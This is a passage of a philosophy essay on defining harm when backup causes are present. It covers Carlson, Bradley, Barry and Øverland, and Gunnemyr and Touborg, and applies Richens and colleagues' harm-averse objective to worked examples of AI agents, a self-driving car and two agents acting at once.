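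Defenders of CCA could also answer Wingårdh by using expected welfare. Suppose that without the collision the cyclist would have had a 99% chance of a welfare of 100 and a 1% chance of 0, which gives an expected welfare of 99. If the collision leaves the cyclist with 40, its harm is 59, even if there is a tie between worlds. Suppose instead that an assassin kills a dictator whose remaining life is worth 100, and that a backup assassin would have failed only one time in a hundred. Without the first assassin, the dictator's expected welfare would have been 1, so the harm of the killing is 1. Using expected welfare therefore solves the problem in the ordinary case but barely changes CCA's verdict on preemption.

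## Whether harm should guide choices or judge them afterwards

If killing the dictator does a harm of only 1, an assassin who considered only harm would have almost no reason not to shoot. An investigator who later asked what the assassin had done to the dictator would learn little from that figure. Part of the dispute over backup causes is about whether a definition of harm should serve to guide choices, as it would for the assassin, or to judge them afterwards, as it would for the investigator.

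### Carlson's darts

Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that CCA fails as a guide to choice even when nobody else is involved. He starts from the principle, which he considers a platitude, that you have a reason of self-interest to do one available action rather than another if only the first would benefit you, or if only the second would harm you.

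He then describes a game in which you can throw a dart at either of two boards of the same size. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200, hitting board 2 wins $100, and a miss wins nothing. You are good enough to hit either board, but not to hit the ring on purpose. If you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything.

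CCA compares each hit with what would have happened without it. Hitting board 1 harms you because it leaves you $200 worse off than hitting the ring, while hitting board 2 benefits you because it leaves you $100 better off than missing. The principle then implies that you have a reason to go for $100 rather than $1,000, but Carlson can't think of one.

A defender might deny that you would have hit the ring, since you might have missed altogether. Hitting board 1 then neither harms nor benefits you, but hitting board 2 still benefits you, so the conflict remains. Comparing only deliberate actions doesn't help either. Carlson adds a third board worth $2,000, which you would have hit instead of board 1, and a fourth worth nothing, which you would have hit instead of board 2.

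He makes the same point about events that nobody chooses. A machine tosses one of two coins. Coin 1 wins you $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails, while coin 2 loses you $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If either coin lands tails, it would otherwise have landed heads. On CCA, tails on coin 1 harms you and tails on coin 2 benefits you, though you have no reason to prefer tails on coin 2.

Carlson also considers comparing each action with the best one available. This fits the principle for actions, but it makes every withheld gift a harm, as does the similar rule for the thief and the marksman.

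The problem arises because each option is measured against a different alternative, as in the earlier case of the four buttons. Using one default for all the options solves the problem, at least when the outcomes are certain. If the default is not to throw, board 1 benefits you by $1,000 and board 2 by $100. In general, if one action leaves you above a fixed level and another doesn't, the first leaves you better off than the second. Richens and colleagues compare every action with one default, so Carlson's case doesn't count against their definition.

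A defender of CCA could also say that you should aim at board 1 simply because $1,000 is more than $100. That is true, but that reason doesn't depend on the concepts of harm or benefit.

### Bradley's case for doing without harm

Bradley's case for dropping the notion of harm starts from seven requirements for an account of it. Unruh borrows three of them in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*: an account should classify cases correctly, stay neutral between theories of welfare and explain what all harms have in common. Bradley also required an account to make sense of why harm matters for prudence and morality. He judged that the existing accounts failed badly and concluded that the notion should "go the way of phlogiston", a phrase Johansson and Risberg quote.

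Backup causes show how these requirements can conflict, since each seems to need a different comparison. An account has to ignore the cannonball to count Batman's heart attack as a serious harm. But it has to include the cannonball to explain why harm matters to the person who suffers it because, as Bradley grants, a doomed Batman has no reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball kills him.

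Stating the comparison explicitly avoids Carlson's problem, because hitting board 1 rather than board 2 is a benefit. Bradley objects that almost every act would then be a harm compared with one alternative and a benefit compared with another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming people or break a rule requiring them to benefit people.

One way to resist Bradley is to relax the requirements. Rabenberg finds five of the seven unobjectionable, but thinks that the two about prudential and moral importance are plausible only on weak readings. On a weak enough reading, the heart attack could harm Batman even though he had no reason to prevent it. Eggleston replies differently, arguing that people who want to avoid harming others need a definite answer to whether a particular act harmed a particular person, and that tort law needs one too. Bradley could accept this, since it shows only that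 the concept of harm would be useful if it were not defective. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several claims, including that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and argues that none of them makes a good case against the concept.

Johansson and Risberg have the best reply to Bradley, who blames the concept of harm for the failure of its definitions. Those definitions may have failed because they relied on counterfactuals or causes alone. If harming people is adversely affecting their well-being, harms have something in common and it is clear why they matter. This is a good defence of the concept, but it is less useful to someone facing a choice, because the analysis doesn't determine how much weight to give the effect of one shot when another is already on its way.

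### Joining in damage that will happen anyway

We can ask what people have reason to do in these cases without first deciding whether they would harm anyone. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, set the definition of harm aside and ask whether it is wrong to join in damage that will happen anyway. In their main example, 51 people shovel garden waste into a lake. The water rises over a small island and drowns Robinson, who lives there. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him. Tom, one of the 51, knows that his load will make no difference.

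A sceptic says that Tom has no reason to stop, since Tom's load leaves Robinson no worse off. Barry and Øverland don't try to refute this, but they point out that Robinson could permissibly impose a much heavier burden on each of the 51 than on a bystander if that were the only way to protect himself. The sceptic then has to explain why Tom should be liable to bear that burden if he had no duty to bear any to avoid drowning Robinson.

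Several familiar explanations of why Tom has a reason not to shovel his waste into the lake face objections. A flat ban on shovelling waste into lakes is implausible, because doing so often hurts nobody. Another explanation asks what would happen if everyone did the same, but the answer depends on how one describes the act, since everyone could safely shovel waste "when doing so makes no difference". Shelly Kagan argues that someone who buys a chicken has some chance of triggering an order for 25 more, but a small chance of making a difference can't give Tom a reason, because he knows that he won't make a difference. Some legal theorists count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Tom's load passes this test, but Barry and Øverland object that a rock flying through a window that another rock had just shattered would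 pass it too.

On their own proposal, the weight of Tom's reason depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely he is to be among those whose acts actually bring it about. If only the first 40 loads flood the island and Tom's is equally likely to be any of the 51, his chance is 40 in 51, or about 78%. If one load were enough, it would be 1 in 51. They also hold that the reason is weaker than it would be if Robinson's life depended on Tom. Tom may add his load if he must to save someone else from drowning, but not just to help a friend tidy her garden.

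In Two Shooters, each bullet plausibly contributes to the death, so by this proposal each gunman has a strong reason not to shoot. A man who knows he is firing into a corpse has no such reason. These results are sensible, and they don't require deciding whether each shot does harm. But Tom's reason weakens as more people join in. If 1,000 people shovel waste and 40 loads are enough, his chance of contributing falls to 4%. In a large enough crowd, each member would have almost no reason of this kind to stop, and the question is pressing for carbon emissions because so many people emit.

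### Making an outcome more or less secure

On Gunnemyr and Touborg's (2022) account in *Reasons for action*, you have a reason to do one thing rather than another if it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure, whether or not you contribute to the outcome. An outcome that occurs is more secure the more that would have to be different for it not to occur. An outcome that doesn't occur has negative security, and it is less secure the more that would have to be different for it to occur.

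In one of their cases, three people paint their boats. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use a toxic paint, and all three do. If one of them had used a safer paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but only one more person would have had to switch to save it, instead of two. So each of them had a reason to use the safer paint.

Gunnemyr and Touborg support this verdict with a principle. If people end up with a worse outcome than they could have produced by acting differently, at least one of them failed to do what they had reason to do. Since the three boat owners are in the same position, all three failed to do what they had reason to do.

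People do not always have a reason to do what could have helped. Two players on opposite sides of a wall each win a million dollars if both raise their hands or both keep them down. Both raise them. Keeping a hand down could have helped if the other player had done the same. But the other player raised a hand, so neither had a reason to keep theirs down. The security account gives the right answer here because it starts from what the other player actually did.

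On this account, each gunman in Two Shooters has a reason not to fire, because the victim would then be one choice away from surviving instead of two. Gunnemyr and Touborg consider every combination of the choices open to the people involved and, as a rule of thumb, hold everything else fixed. If we also hold the other gunman's choice fixed, the reason disappears. They think intuitions about such cases waver because people switch between letting the other person's choice vary and holding it fixed.

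The rule of thumb has the plausible consequence that, with the cannonball held fixed, a rescuer has no reason to prevent Batman's heart attack, because doing so wouldn't make his survival any more secure. This agrees with Bradley's remark about what Batman should care about. It also means that the rule treats a natural backup differently from a human one.

According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Frank Hindriks objects that a principle of obligation based on this account is too flexible and gives the wrong verdicts when people are robustly unwilling to act in a certain way. Another limitation is that Gunnemyr and Touborg leave open how strong these reasons are. If a gunman's shot would also save a bystander, the account implies that he has a reason to hold fire, but not whether it outweighs his reason to shoot.

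### Putting a weight on harm

Designers of an artificial agent can't leave the weights open. Richens and colleagues propose that it should maximise the expected value of

V = U − λh,

where U is the user's utility, h is the harm of the action compared with the default, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. Expected utility already counts each loss once, so this agent accepts a unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit.

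Richens and colleagues show how avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. Alice invests $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however much weight it gives to risk, and may cancel the investment instead. The harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return, because it doesn't count losses she would have suffered without its help.

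They also applied the objective to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The dose that reduced symptoms most was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the recommended dose fell to 17.3 mg. By giving up 2% of the drug's effect, a doctor could reduce the expected harm by 90%.

Neither example has a backup that would cause the same loss. The calculations below follow from the objective but don't appear in the paper. Suppose a shortcut gains the user 1 but causes a loss of 100. If the agent refrains, a backup causes the same loss with probability q. Refraining is the default, and λ is 10.

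1. If the agent takes the shortcut, the user's utility is 1 − 100 = −99.
2. If it refrains, the expected utility is −100q. The harm is 0, because refraining is the default.
3. With probability q, the user would have had −100 anyway, so the shortcut does no harm. With probability 1 − q, the user would have had 0, so it does a harm of 99. The expected harm is 99(1 − q).
4. The expected V of the shortcut is −99 − 10 × 99(1 − q) = 990q − 1089.
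5. The agent takes the shortcut if 990q − 1089 is greater than −100q, which means that q is greater than 1089/1090, or about 0.9991.

With λ at 0, the agent would take the shortcut once q exceeded 0.99. Harm aversion makes the agent require a more reliable backup, but no finite λ makes it refuse the shortcut when the backup is certain, because the harm is then zero.

Blocking the path from the agent's choice to the backup changes this. The backup stays idle if the agent takes the shortcut, so we keep it idle in the comparison, where the user has 0. The harm is now 99 whatever q is, and V is −99 − 990 = −1089. Refraining never scores below −100, so the agent refrains at every q. When the backup is certain, this leaves the user 1 worse off than the shortcut would, which seems a small loss to accept for an agent that doesn't cause damage just because something else would.

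Harm aversion can also lead to much worse outcomes. In the earlier case of the car and the fence, suppose the driver loses 10 if the car steers into the fence and 100 if it crashes. The comparison blocks the path to the crash, so the driver would have been unhurt, and steering counts as a harm of 10. With λ = 10, steering scores −10 − 100 = −110 and doing nothing scores −100, so the car lets the crash happen. At this λ, it would accept an injury only if it were less than an eleventh of the loss it averted. Lowering λ to 1 gives the intuitive result in both cases: the car steers, and the other agent still refuses the shortcut. But Richens and colleagues think that medicine calls for a relatively large λ, so a value that suits averted crashes may be too low for choosing drugs.

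### Two agents at once

Now suppose two such agents serve the same user and choose at the same moment. Each shortcut taken gains the user 1. The loss of 100 happens once, whether one or both agents take the shortcut. Each agent's default is to refrain, and λ is again 10. The table gives the basic harm and the score for one agent.

| The other agent | This agent | User's utility | This agent's harm | This agent's score |
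|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refrains | Takes the shortcut | −99 | 99 | −1089 |
| Takes the shortcut | Refrains | −99 | 0 | −99 |
| Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | −98 | 0 | −98 |

Each agent does better by making the same choice as the other. Both refraining and both taking the shortcut are therefore stable, in the sense that neither agent can raise its score by changing only its own choice. When both take the shortcut, the user ends up with −98 instead of 0, but the harm of each act is 0.

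As in Two Shooters, blocking paths doesn't help, because neither agent's choice influences the other's and there is no path between them to block.

To end up in the bad outcome, an agent would have to be very confident that the other will take the shortcut. It takes the shortcut itself only when it puts that probability above 1089/1090, the same threshold as for the backup. Two agents with long records of each other's choices might be that confident.

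Gunnemyr and Touborg's principle implies that something has gone wrong when both agents act, because together they could have left the user with 0. Each agent had a reason to refrain, because refraining would have left the user one choice away from avoiding the loss instead of two. But both agents did what their objective recommends.

A different penalty for harm would fix this. The two shortcuts together do a harm of 98, compared with both agents refraining. If each agent that acts has to count all of this harm, then acting when the other acts scores −98 − 980 = −1078, while refraining scores −99. Each agent then does better to refrain whatever the other does. The penalty must apply only to agents that act. If both agents had to count the joint harm in every case, refraining while the other acts would score −99 − 990 = −1089, and acting would again be better. The designer therefore needs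 a rule for which acts belong together and who took part in them, which theories of plural harm try to provide.

### One definition or two

Formally, one definition of harm can be used both to guide choices and to judge them afterwards, but the inputs are where the difficulty lies. Richens and colleagues first define the harm an action did, given its outcome, and then average this over the possible outcomes to get the expected harm before the action.

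After an accident, investigators who used the basic measure would find that a shortcut did no harm if a backup was certain to cause the same loss, even though the shortcut caused it. If they measured harm with the backup's path blocked, they would find a harm of 99. In the car case, the same setting gives a harm of 10 for the driver's injury. That is a reasonable starting point for compensation, even if steering into the fence was right. Barry and Øverland describe a common view that people who permissibly harm bystanders usually still owe them compensation. But a car that chose by this setting, with λ at 10, would have let the crash happen.

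The available evidence also differs before and after the act. Beforehand, an agent has to estimate q. Afterwards, investigators can't tell from the record of the accident whether the backup would have caused the loss, because it never ran. Those who use the basic measure have to test the backup separately, while those who use a measure that blocks its path can ignore it.

Philosophers who don't rely on the word "harm" also separate guiding choices from judging them afterwards. Barry and Øverland think that a detailed account of whose waste flooded the island would correctly identify who contributed to Robinson's death, but wouldn't explain why Tom should have kept his waste out of the lake. They use the account to decide who should pay compensation. Those who actually brought about the death should pay first, and if nobody can tell who they were, everyone who took the risk should normally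 share the cost equally. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, bases reasons on security but holds that people are blameworthy for an outcome if and only if their poor quality of will was a cause of it.

Using separate measures creates a practical problem because people act on what they expect to pay afterwards. A developer who is liable for 99 when an agent takes a shortcut has a reason to make the agent refuse, even when the backup is certain. Similarly, a developer who is liable for 10 when a car hits a fence, but for nothing when it fails to prevent a crash, has a reason to make the car do nothing. A court could avoid this by holding developers liable only for what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm, which excludes acts that left the person better off than the alternative would have. That would excuse the car, but it would also excuse the shortcut when the backup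 is certain, since the user would otherwise have been worse off by 1. The two cases then differ only in how much the act saved the person, 90 for the car and 1 for the shortcut, and the court would have to decide how large a saving excuses an act.
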